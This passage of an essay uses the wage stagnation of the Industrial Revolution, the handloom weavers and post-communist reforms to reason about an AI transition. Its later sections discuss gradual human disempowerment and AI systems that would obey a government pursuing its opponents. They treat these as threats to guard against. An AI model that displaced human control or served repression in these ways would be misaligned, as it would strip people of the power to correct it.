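
Some of the disagreement is arithmetic. Crafts calculates that Allen's method gives a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, not 46 per cent. The 12 per cent figure for wage growth comes from an older series by the historian Charles Feinstein, whereas Allen's own price index gives 18 per cent. These two corrections shrink the gap between output and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21 without new data. Two more optimistic wage series give rises of 35 per cent and 46.5 per cent over the same sixty years. If either is right, wages roughly kept up with output or overtook it, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them. The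 higher figure is Gregory Clark's, and Allen replies that wage growth still pauses when Clark's prices are used, though workers lose less ground.

The choice of prices matters most for labour's share. Suppose a mill keeps paying a weaver the same money wage while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The weaver can buy only as much bread as before, but the mill has to sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage, so labour has become twice as expensive measured in cloth. Comparing the wage with the price of bread is the right way to measure the weaver's standard of living, but studying how the mill divides its income requires comparing it with the price of cloth.

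The same holds for a whole country. If *w* is the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price of what the country produces and *Y* its output, labour's share is *wL/pY*, which is the same as (*w/p*) divided by (*Y/L*). Allen had to use the cost of living for *p*, because nobody had yet published annual estimates of the price of British output. Crafts had them. British export prices had fallen a great deal relative to import prices, and the two measures of wages come apart after 1800. Rounded to whole numbers, with 1770 set at 100, his figures are:

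| Year | Output per worker | Wages at the prices workers paid | Wages at the prices of British output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

On these figures, labour received 61 per cent of national income in 1770 and 60 per cent in 1860, after dipping to about 56 per cent around 1800. Profits rose from 17 to 31 per cent, almost entirely at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent. Crafts calls this a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich. Foreigners presumably gained too, since they could buy British cloth more cheaply.

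This affects Allen's model as well as his headline figures, because he fitted it to a fall in labour's share from 68 to 58 per cent between 1770 and 1860. If the share hardly fell, the model explains something that didn't happen. But workers still gained little by Crafts's figures, which show their wages buying only 12 per cent more after fifty years of famous inventions. He attributes this mainly to slow productivity growth, which left little to share out.

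Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* estimates families' living standards by adjusting earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of moving to towns. It finds that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 per cent over a long lifetime, from the 1780s to the 1850s.

### More people and longer years

If a country's population grows faster than its farmland and equipment, each extra worker usually adds less output than the one before, which pushes wages down. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) try to separate this effect from that of productivity in England between 1250 and 1870. They treat the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population, as a kind of experiment. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, they estimate that wages rose by about 0.7 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in population.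 By the same rule, if productivity and population both rose by 10 per cent, wages would rise by only about 3 per cent.

For the industrial period they relax the rule, because coal was replacing firewood and animal power and land was becoming less of a constraint. They still find that rapid population growth is enough to explain why wages stagnated while productivity grew. But they date the stagnation earlier than Allen does. It runs from about 1730 to 1800 in the building labourers' wages they use, and lasts a few decades longer in Allen's or Feinstein's series.

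The two explanations overlap more than they seem to, since the pause also disappears from Allen's model when he removes population growth. In explaining what the growing population was short of, Allen emphasises capital, which investors could eventually supply, while Bouscasse and colleagues emphasise land, which technology made less important.

Workers in England gained a little between 1770 and 1820, but by 1820 they were much better off than they would have been if the population had grown as fast without industrialisation. Population growth averaged about 0.4 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 and 1.1 per cent over the next fifty years. According to Crafts, growth that fast would have reduced real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. Crafts and Mills, in *Considering the Counterfactual*, reach a similar conclusion from simulations in which the same population boom comes before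 the Industrial Revolution and has catastrophic effects on wages.

That defence of industrialisation works only if the population boom would have happened anyway. Crafts and Mills treat the boom largely as an outside shock. Bouscasse and colleagues think that productivity growth caused the population to grow, in which case the downward pressure on wages was an effect of the transition.

How much people worked is also somewhat uncertain. Most historians have estimated yearly incomes by multiplying a day's wage by 250 days. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) instead uses 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year, plus an estimate for board and lodging. Dividing this yearly pay by the daily wage gives the number of days a casual labourer would have needed to work to earn as much. That number rose from fewer than 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial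 Revolution.

A labourer on a shilling a day who goes from working 250 days a year to 300 raises his yearly income by a fifth, from £12 10s to £15, but his daily pay hasn't changed and he has lost fifty free days. Humphries and Weisdorf accept that workers probably made their gains by working more days a year. They don't know whether people chose this to buy new goods or had no alternative, and the answer greatly affects whether the extra income counts as a benefit. The extra days also inflate output per worker. Allen didn't correct for them, and he admits that some of the growth in his figures may come from people working harder.

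The method assumes that day labourers and yearly servants earned about the same over a year. This assumption became harder to check as yearly contracts grew rarer, and by 1871 they covered only about 16 per cent of hired farm workers. Humphries and Weisdorf tested it by assuming that day labourers earned a premium of between 5 and 25 per cent, and the trend hardly changed. Their series gives a more favourable picture of the industrial period than Allen's, but even it shows labour's share of income falling from over 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century to a low of less than 60 per cent during early industrialisation. Much of that fall came before there were any factories.

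The average real wage rose between 1780 and 1840 in all of these series. Wages alone indicate less harm than Manheim describes, but his case also rests on disease, pollution and deaths at work, which a wage index doesn't measure.

### The handloom weavers

Some workers did far worse than the average. Making cotton cloth means spinning raw cotton into yarn and then weaving the yarn, and inventors mechanised spinning first. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s but only 300 hours with the machines of about 1795. This put many home spinners out of work. Weavers still worked by hand, however, and they suddenly had a great deal of cheap yarn to weave.

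Thousands of people, including many former spinners, took up handloom weaving. It was easy to learn, cost little to set up, and let a family work at home. By some accounts, weavers in the good years between 1780 and 1800 could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Protests against spinning machines died out after 1779, and many economists came to expect that other machines would cause just as little hardship.

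Weaving turned out very differently. The average handloom weaver earned 240 pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820. Crafts reports that by 1830 the figure was 75 pence, the same as in 1770, before the boom. Someone who became a weaver at 20 in 1805, when pay peaked, would have seen it fall by nearly three-quarters by the age of 45. A parliamentary committee calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income could buy, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The amount fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds in the early 1820s.

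Factory workers in cotton earned about 120 pence a week throughout, so by 1820 a weaver would have been better off in a factory. Some stayed at the loom because they valued their independence, but Acemoglu and Johnson think most had nowhere else to go. Spinning was already mechanised, factories weren't hiring nearly fast enough, and no other industry near the Lancashire cotton towns was booming. The weavers also couldn't do much to protect themselves, since workers had no legal right to bargain collectively and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Some of their anger went into demands for the vote.

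The power loom can't explain all of the collapse of handloom weaving, though it usually gets the blame. In 1820, factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, while 240,000 people still wove by hand. That was 56,000 more than in 1806, even though pay had fallen by more than half. Pay seems to have fallen more because too many people entered an easy trade than because machines displaced them. The power loom did most of its damage later. By the mid-1820s it could be up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

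Mechanised spinning made the later losses worse, because it drew so many people into weaving, which was mechanised next. Anyone who judged weaving in 1800 by its pay and rising employment would have thought it a good trade for their children.

Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that evidence about the weavers also changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics. He told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book withdrawing the claim. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if it also creates new tasks for people or enough hiring in related work, and if workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. Mechanised spinning led to more hiring in related work for a while because it created jobs for weavers, but mechanised weaving created few jobs for the people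 it replaced.

Other people found new kinds of work. Crafts notes that the number of lower-middle-class families in England rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. The new work was little help to a weaver of 50, but it may have helped his grandchildren.

### Places that recover without their workers

A similar difference between a place and its people appears in recent American history, though in the best-studied case the cause was imports from China rather than a machine. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Brendan Price estimated in 2016 that the United States lost 2 million to 2.4 million jobs to Chinese competition from 1999 to 2011. Their estimate included jobs at suppliers and at local businesses that had depended on factory workers' spending.

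Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues followed the places and the workers up to 2019 in *Places versus People* (2025). After 2010, the number of jobs in the affected areas more than recovered, but manufacturing kept shrinking and a smaller proportion of people had work. Most of the new jobs were in fairly low-paid services such as health care, education, shops and restaurants. Hardly any of the recovery came from former factory workers changing industry. The new jobs went mainly to young adults who had been children when the imports arrived, and to immigrants taking their first American job.

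Fewer people moved out of the declining areas than before, and fewer moved in, although economists had often assumed that people would leave such areas for better ones. Most of the original workers stayed in work but did not regain their old earnings, and they grew older in towns that were changing around them. An earlier study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song found that between 1992 and 2007, a worker in an industry heavily exposed to Chinese imports earned almost half a year's pay less in total than a similar worker in a lightly exposed one.

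Half a year's pay over sixteen years is a serious loss, but far less severe than the weavers' ruin. It is also an average, so some workers lost much more. More worryingly, by 2019 a new generation had mostly replaced the one that was hurt, so looking only at the number of jobs in these towns that year would give the false impression that the original workers had adjusted.

In some places, industrialisation also benefited workers almost from the start. Using wages from 667 Prussian localities, Becker and Hornung found in *Industrialization and the Return to Labor* that unskilled workers in coal-rich regions began to gain once industrialisation accelerated in the 1850s, and that their advantage grew until the First World War. The study compares regions with one another, so it doesn't show whether wages kept up with output. But it suggests that a pause like Britain's isn't inevitable. Prussia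 started later, and its employers could buy machines that others had spent decades improving.

The benefits to a place can last for more than a century. RFBerlin's *From Steam Power to Artificial Intelligence* describes a comparison of German regions by how many steam engines they had in 1875. An extra 4.6 engines per thousand workers is associated with wages that are 2.3 to 3.7 per cent higher today, and nearly half of that difference reflects more productive firms. The regions may have differed in other ways that attracted both engines and good firms, so steam might not explain the whole wage difference.

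### The bones of early farmers

Farming is Manheim's strongest case, because the change took thousands of years and the first farmers seem to have been less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people came to depend on maize around AD 1150, the anthropologist George Armelagos and his colleagues compared burials from before and after. Bone damage they linked to anaemia became about four times as common, and estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

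Height is another clue, since children who are often ill or hungry grow less. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to earlier hunter-gatherers, the first farmers were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected. After a further adjustment for ancestry, the difference fell to 2.8 centimetres, which is small enough to be due to chance. People then became taller again, relative to their predicted heights, through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

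Skeletal evidence can also be misleading. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that an infection may damage the bones of a child who survives it for years but leaves no mark on those of a child who dies quickly. More damaged bones in a cemetery can therefore mean that more people lived through their illnesses. The average age at death also falls when a village starts having more children, because more of the people buried there are children, even if everyone's chance of surviving each year is unchanged. Farming populations did grow, so the drop from 26 years to 19 probably overstates the harm.

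The evidence still favours the view that early farmers were less healthy, at least in many places. It gives less support to Manheim's claim that health and lifespans were much worse for ten thousand years, because Europeans had regained much of their lost height by the Iron Age. Farming changed people's lives so slowly that no one could have compared life before and after the transition.

### Manheim's list and his odds

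To look beyond farming and industry, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. It listed farming, writing, iron-working, fossil fuels, and, as one group, electricity, computing and telecommunications. When he asked about their near-term impact, it mentioned only benefits. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been net negative for most of the people it first affected, and it gave one for all five.

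He discloses all of this and calls the second question leading. He is right, and the problem is serious, because someone could make a similarly plausible case against almost any big technology. The list adds very little to the two examples he started from.

Manheim's claim that over a third of Britain's population worked in a factory in 1840 is also doubtful. By Crafts's figures, textiles, metals and machine-making together accounted for 13.4 per cent of employment in 1851, and some of those people still worked at home or in small workshops. All industry combined employed more than 40 per cent of workers, so Manheim may have counted builders, tailors and shoemakers as factory hands. Most British workers never experienced factory discipline, but many lived in the towns that factories created, where conditions could be appalling. Acemoglu and Johnson cite parts of Manchester where 7,095 people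 shared 33 privies, or about 215 people to each.

Manheim argues that technologies that change production or coordination tend to help whoever is already powerful, and others may suffer for it. He counts vaccines and sanitation as exceptions because they help their users directly. Better privies would belong with them, and he would probably add refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since spinning machines changed production and still gave weavers two very good decades. AI could be on both sides of it. A vaccine that AI helped to design would benefit patients like any other vaccine, while an AI system that replaced junior lawyers would be more like the power loom.

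Manheim also speculates about how long AI's bad period might last. By his count, the bad period for farming lasted 10,000 years and the one for industry about 100, so the one for AI might be over in a single terrible year. He is extrapolating from two points, both uncertain. Britain's bad period could have lasted anywhere from about thirty to seventy years, depending on the wage series, and in Crafts's version labour's share of income dipped only briefly.

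Manheim's two-to-one odds that even a good AI outcome will include such a period imply a probability of about 67 per cent. Even a period of a few weeks would count, which makes the bet easier to win, but there would have to be widespread agreement that AI was clearly doing more harm than good. Industrial Britain might not pass that test, because specialists still disagree, after well over a century of study, about whether workers' wages kept up with output. The harm to handloom weavers is much easier to agree on, but they were a minority, and the bet is about the overall effect.

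The past cases are too few and too different to yield a probability for AI, but people can use them to identify mechanisms to look for now. In Allen's model, workers wait for their gains because new technology needs more capital than anyone has yet built. AI's demand for data centres and power stations could have a similar effect, raising profits while those remain scarce. The population explanation may be relevant even to countries with low birth rates. In that explanation, wages fell behind because the number of workers grew faster than the things they needed to work with, and AI that can do a person's job adds to the supply of workers far more quickly than births ever did. But AI doesn't add to the number of people who live on wages, so the average person could still be better off if they owned some of the machines.

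## Whether the transition determines the end state

Kinder doubts that society will end up the same however the AI transition goes, though a transition can ruin one generation without changing the society its grandchildren inherit. She writes that "the transition partly is the destination," because the political and social arrangements people make during it will decide what kind of society they live in afterwards. If the United States handles it badly, she expects protectionism that cripples the technology, populist governments that crack down on AI, or so much resentment that nobody can pass sensible policy. A benign Reality 3 might then never arrive.

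Her comparison of post-war Britain with equally rich West Germany is a poor test, and she gives no data for it. Germany had had compulsory health insurance since the 1880s, so part of the difference between the two welfare states existed long before the transition that supposedly caused it. West Germany, unlike Britain, was also recovering from dictatorship, defeat and partition. The comparison shows that equally rich countries can differ a great deal, but not that their transitions caused the differences.

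A better test would use a group of countries that started with similar institutions, aimed for roughly the same end state and took different routes to it. The countries that emerged from the collapse of communism come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

### The transition trough

Many economists expected life in the post-communist countries to get worse before it got better. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski described this as a valley that a country has to cross to reach higher hills. In earlier work on the transition from capitalism to socialism, he had called the same kind of dip a *transition trough*.

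Imagine people earn 100 a year without a reform. With it, they earn 80 a year for three years and 130 a year after that. By the end of the third year, the reform has cost each person 60. They then gain 30 a year, so they break even after five years. A voter who looks four years ahead compares 370 with 400 and rejects the reform. Over ten years, the same voter would have been 150 better off with it.

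Voters are less likely to support the reform if they doubt it will work. Suppose a voter looks ten years ahead but thinks the reform might fail and leave incomes at 80 for good. Success would bring in 1,150 over the decade, failure 800, and no reform 1,000. The voter should support the reform only if its chance of success is at least 57 per cent. After two bad years the case for carrying on is stronger, since only one bad year is left, but by then two years of falling incomes suggest to voters that the reform isn't working.

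The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who supported socialism, used the trough to examine whether a rich democracy could vote its way there. In *Ruptural Transformation* (2009), a chapter of his book *Envisioning Real Utopias*, he concluded that a sharp break with capitalism probably wouldn't survive, even if socialism would eventually make most people better off and nobody resisted it violently. The change would disrupt supply chains, credit and prices, and investors would start moving their money out beforehand. While incomes were falling, people would struggle to tell whether the reform was going to succeed. The middle class would probably have a deeper and longer trough than the working class, so the coalition behind the reform would be likely to split.

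The government would then have to accept defeat at the next election or hold on to power undemocratically. Wright thought that holding on would destroy what the government was trying to build. Officials who spend years suppressing dissent create a system that rewards ruthlessness, and the independent groups that a democracy needs don't survive it. The country might get through the trough, but it would be an authoritarian state by the end. Wright's argument is a more precise version of Kinder's claim because it explains how the means of surviving a transition could become the end state.

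*Weekly Reading Interrogations #3* (2005), a set of seminar notes with comments by Wright, quotes Przeworski's conclusion that radical programmes tend to take reforms further in a democracy than gradual ones, even when voters would rather have started gradually. Wright points out that "radical" means fast in this model, and that both programmes contain the same reforms. If voters are likely to turn against a reform halfway through, a fast programme has a better chance of passing the point of no return first.

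### How deep the trough was after 1989

Most of the new governments in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union said they wanted a market economy, but they disagreed about how to create one. Supporters of rapid reform, which critics called shock therapy, wanted to free prices, open trade and privatise state firms more or less at once. Gradualists wanted to spread the changes out so that banks, courts and welfare systems could keep up.

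The region's output fell, as expected. It dropped by an average of 4.5 per cent in 1990 and about 17 per cent in 1992, and had almost stopped falling by 1995, according to figures in *Winners Take All* by the political scientist Joel Hellman (1998). Official statistics probably exaggerate the loss, since some of the old output was goods nobody wanted and some new private business went unrecorded.

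Przeworski's theory implies that the countries that reformed most boldly should have had the deepest economic troughs. Hellman tested this by grouping countries according to a World Bank index of how far they had freed prices, trade and the entry of private firms. He also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which rises as incomes become less equal.

| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 (1989 = 100) | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
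|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% |
| Slow | 72 | 30% |

The countries that reformed only partway did worst on both measures. Hellman doesn't claim that partial reform caused this, and differences in starting conditions are an obvious alternative explanation. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic were closer to Western markets than most of the former Soviet Union and had spent less time under communism, which could have both made bold reform easier and made the trough shallower.

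### The deaths in Russia

The harm included early deaths as well as economic losses. Male life expectancy in Russia fell to 57.4 years in 1994, the lowest ever recorded there, according to *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia*. Premature deaths among men rose by about two-thirds, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*.

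Researchers dispute how many of these people died because of the way their governments ran the transition. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) linked higher death rates among working-age men to mass privatisation, the rapid transfer of state firms to private owners. It suggested that job losses were the main reason. *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski, 2010) questioned the finding using the same data.

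The economist John Earle disputed the claim that privatisation raised mortality by causing job losses. Writing for CEPR, a network of economists, he described a study of nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine had inherited from socialism. Privatised firms did not systematically cut jobs compared with similar firms that stayed state-owned, and those sold to foreigners usually took on 10 to 30 per cent more people. Earle accepted that privatisation might have raised mortality in some other way.

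One possibility is that workers lost more than a wage, because in many Soviet towns a single enterprise provided housing, health care and nurseries as well as most of the good jobs. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared ten Russian towns where the main employer was almost entirely privatised within two years with ten similar towns that privatised more slowly. Interviewers asked almost 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Of the men in the analysis, 11 per cent in the fast towns had died by the end of 1998, compared with 9 per cent in the slow ones. After adjustments for age, drinking, smoking and other differences, mortality was 13 per cent higher in the fast towns (confidence interval 1 to 26 per cent).

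This evidence is better than a comparison of whole countries, but still uncertain. The lower end of the range is close to no effect, and people were recalling their relatives' lives about twenty years later. Adjusting for drinking could also hide part of the harm if men drank more because of what had happened to their employer.

Alcohol was a major cause of the rise in Russian deaths in the early 1990s. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking had raised life expectancy sharply after 1985, and some of the men who died in the early 1990s were probably heavy drinkers whose deaths it had postponed. *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* calls the result a "mortality wave". *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* adds that the state gave up its controls on alcohol almost overnight, so cheap drink became widely available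 just as people were losing their jobs and going unpaid.

The Czech Republic also privatised quickly, by giving citizens vouchers for shares. Yet mortality there fell fairly steadily through the 1990s, as it did in Poland, according to *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'*. Fast privatisation was evidently not enough by itself to cause a crisis. It may have been much more dangerous in a town where one enterprise ran everything and the state was too poor to take over.

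Death rates among Russian men later fell a long way, so high mortality was not a permanent feature of the new society. A transition can therefore do irreversible harm, as this one did to the men who died and their families, without determining the end state. Supporting Kinder's claim requires evidence of effects that outlast the people who lived through the transition.

### The winners who wanted to stop halfway

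Voters removed reforming governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most, usually in favour of parties that promised milder policies. But the new governments largely kept the reforms. Up to 1994, the World Bank's scores for those six countries fell only in Bulgaria and Slovakia, from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. Leaders with the safest jobs tended to reform least, whereas Poland, which had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997, remained one of the boldest reformers.

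According to Hellman, the more serious opposition came from people who had already profited from reform. For example, the manager of a state oil company might be able to get oil at a fixed domestic price of $5 a barrel. If the government frees foreign trade but not the domestic price, he can sell the same oil abroad for $18 and keep the difference. He will then support free trade in oil and fight any attempt to free the domestic price.

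Managers in several post-communist countries sold subsidised oil and gas abroad. Others took cheap state credit intended for production and lent it out at high interest. Local officials kept competitors out of their regions, and some commercial bankers opposed measures to stabilise the economy because they profited from the instability. These people wanted the transition to stop where it was rather than go back to communism, and they were few, rich and well connected enough to have a good chance of stopping it. In Russia, the richest fifth increased their share of national income by 20 percentage points in about six years.

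If the winners are the danger, as Hellman argues, a government needs voters to help restrain them, rather than protection from voters until the benefits arrive, as Przeworski advised. In *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, Slantchev (2005) tested the two theories on 25 post-communist countries and found that high unemployment didn't endanger reform. Democracies did at least as well as other countries when unemployment was high, and better when it was low. But he judged the progress of reform by inflation and growth, which depend on much else, and he had no direct measure of the winners' influence. His results therefore count against Przeworski more clearly than they support Hellman.

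Supporters of rapid reform can also use Hellman's argument, since the sooner a government frees the domestic oil price, the less time managers have to get rich and buy influence. *Democracy, Governance, and Corruption after Communism* argues that every successful radical break had a parliamentary majority behind it, and that none came about by consensus. Romania never assembled a majority and Russia used its majority poorly, and both got stuck partway through reform.

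But fast reform can create such winners too. A government can free prices in a day, while a competent bank or court takes years to build, and people can make fortunes in the meantime. Hungary reformed gradually, helped by changes it had begun under communism, and still ended up in the same group as Poland. On this evidence, how fast a country started mattered less than whether anyone could stop its reforms halfway.

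Hellman gives Kinder better support than her own example does. A temporary arrangement can last because the transition creates people with the money and the motive to preserve it. But his data end only a few years after communism did, so they can't show how long the halfway economies lasted.

### How early choices about AI could last

*Lock-in* means that a decision or arrangement becomes very hard to reverse. Winners like the oil manager are one cause, and AI could create similar winners. Suppose a government lets companies sell AI agents to the public before it has decided who pays when an agent makes an expensive mistake. The companies would have a financial incentive to support wider sales and oppose a liability law, and each year of sales would give them more money to spend on lobbying.

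A rule can also last because other people build around it. The width of most British railway tracks came from the wagonways of early coal mines. By the time engineers could show the advantages of a wider track, changing would have meant altering bridges, tunnels and trains across the country. Similarly, an early ruling that AI agents may sign contracts or hold property could become very hard to undo once millions of contracts depended on it, even if people no longer thought it wise.

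Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects the most important choices of this kind to come between AGI and superintelligence, and compares them to pouring the concrete for a dam. He fears, for example, that a government will hastily nationalise AI on security grounds and entrench concentrated power. By then, AGI might have put many office workers out of work and made poorer countries desperate, so politicians would be making lasting decisions when they were least able to think clearly. He assumes that this period will last years, and accepts that his argument doesn't apply to a very rapid intelligence explosion.

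Concentrated power is harder to undo than a bad contract law, because the people who hold it can block attempts to reverse it. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order. The computer scientist Boaz Barak worries about AI systems that would never leak, resign or blow the whistle when a government told them to pursue its opponents. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he also points out that courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, which makes it harder for them to check it.

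Barak is much less worried that AI will create a permanent underclass if democracy survives, because he thinks the government would have to act if most voters were suffering. This suggests that protecting free elections should take priority over getting the tax system right, since voters can correct a bad tax system later but may not be able to correct anything if they lose free elections.

### Losing influence gradually

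Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their society without a coup, a rebellious AI or any sudden leap in technology. Elections might continue but no longer give people any real influence.

Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems can't run without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so firms have to make what people want. A state funded by taxes needs its citizens to be educated, productive and reasonably cooperative, while one funded by oil needs them less and often gives them less say.

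Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would make every country more like an oil state. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages, and AI systems would replace officials and soldiers. Politicians could still hold elections, but they would have less to lose by ignoring voters. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind its rivals.

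The obvious remedy, taxing AI and paying everyone an income, can make part of the problem worse. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes.

People might not notice for some time, because they could be getting richer. If an economy grew tenfold while households' share of spending fell from 70 per cent to 14, households would spend twice as much as before, but 86 per cent of the economy would serve something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford.

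This argument is about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it so far. Norway is also an exception to the comparison with oil states, because it grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. It was a democracy before it found the oil, so strong institutions may outlast some of the state's dependence on its citizens that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, fight and pay taxes, and no country has ever tried to do without all three.

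*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If Kinder is right about the backlash, progress might be interrupted. People who had lost good careers would keep their votes for a while, and could use them to block data centres or ban some uses of AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those who resist AI will lose out to those who don't. That argument is persuasive for a single firm, but less so for a large country or several countries acting together.

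*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a simulation in which people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some standard safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't much use as a forecast. The paper's more useful idea is that skills decay when people stop using them. If an agency accepts an AI system's recommendations for long enough, it will eventually employ nobody who could do the work without the system, even if the law still lets staff overrule it.

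### Bad arrangements that people reversed

Many other transitional arrangements looked solid but didn't last. In the decades after the handloom weavers' ruin, Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, legalised trade unions and gave the vote to most working men, so the weavers' grandchildren lived under very different rules from their grandparents. Even railway gauges sometimes changed. The Great Western Railway used a wider track for more than fifty years before converting to the standard gauge.

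Wright's warning about authoritarian transitions has exceptions too. South Korea and Taiwan industrialised under authoritarian governments and then became democracies. Like Poland and Hungary, the post-communist countries Estonia and Slovenia reached a similar outcome by different routes. Estonia reformed rapidly and Slovenia more cautiously, and all four countries joined the European Union on the same day in 2004. The prospect of membership probably helped by giving their governments a common target and outsiders to check their progress. Countries going through an AI transition have no equivalent organisation to join.

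How reassuring this is depends on why the reversals happened. Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention South Korea and Taiwan, and credit much of the change there to the state's need for educated citizens. British workers could strike because the factories couldn't run without them. If people won their rights mainly because others needed their work, AI could remove what made earlier mistakes reversible. If moral argument, religion or divisions among the powerful did more, the historical record is more reassuring. All of these probably contributed, and their effects are hard to separate because no past society could do without its workers.

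### Telling lasting effects from temporary ones

A single measurement can't show whether an effect will last. Suppose two countries start out alike but take different routes through a transition, and after ten years inequality is 20 points higher in one than in the other. If the gap falls to 10 points after twenty years and 5 after thirty, the route had a temporary effect, though it lasted for much of a person's career. If the gap is still 20 points after thirty years, when most of the original managers and ministers have retired, the route probably changed something more durable. Hellman's table is a single early measurement. Researchers could now repeat it with thirty more years of data and check whether the countries that stalled have caught up with others that had similar starting conditions.

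Policymakers are unlikely to want to wait thirty years to learn whether a decision about AI can be reversed. They can judge sooner by asking who would have to agree to the reversal and what those people would lose. A subsidy that expires unless parliament renews it is easier to end than one that continues until parliament repeals it, because the people who benefit have to win a vote to keep it. Policymakers can also check whether reversal is getting more expensive. If a city could replace the AI system that administers its benefits for £1 million this year but would need £10 million in three years, because it is dismissing the staff who understand the rules, then a decision that looks temporary is becoming permanent.

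Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much influence had moved from people to machines, but not whether people could take it back. To test this, a government could switch off an AI system for a week each year and have its staff do the work. Poor results in the first year might only mean staff were out of practice. But if the results got worse every year, and ministers began cancelling the exercise because the department couldn't cope, its reliance on the system would be close to locked in, even if the law still gave people control.

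## How fast to go through a dangerous transition

A society can sometimes reverse a bad decision about AI, but extinction is permanent. For people who think AI could kill everyone, the best speed for the transition is the one humanity is most likely to survive. That speed depends on where the danger comes from.

### State risk and step risk

A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates with time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect it. A *step risk* comes from moving from one condition to another. Bostrom drew the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls step risk "transition risk".

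Suppose a family lives under a crumbling cliff and can leave only by crossing a flooded river. Every night they stay adds to the chance that the cliff will fall on them, which is a reason to go soon. The river endangers them only once, when they cross it, so they have a reason to wait only if the water is going down.

An EA Forum post argues that most of the risk of human extinction comes from step risks, which arise from making a particular transition, rather than state risks, which accumulate for as long as a condition lasts. It reasons that natural dangers are usually state risks, while the much larger human-made ones are usually step risks. Nuclear weapons are a human-made exception, because the danger of nuclear war accumulates for as long as countries keep them. AI could involve both kinds of risk. Launching the first superintelligence would be a step, whereas a world full of AI systems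 that could help terrorists design a pathogen would be dangerous every year it lasted.

### A model of when to go

The simplest model of this choice, one of several that Bostrom (2026) reviews in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only survival. Suppose that each year without superintelligence carries a small chance *m* of a fatal disaster. Launching superintelligence carries a one-off chance *p* of disaster, but a successful launch removes the yearly danger for good. Safety research reduces *p* from its starting value *p₀* at a yearly rate *s*. If people launch after *t* years, their chance of surviving is:

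e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−st))

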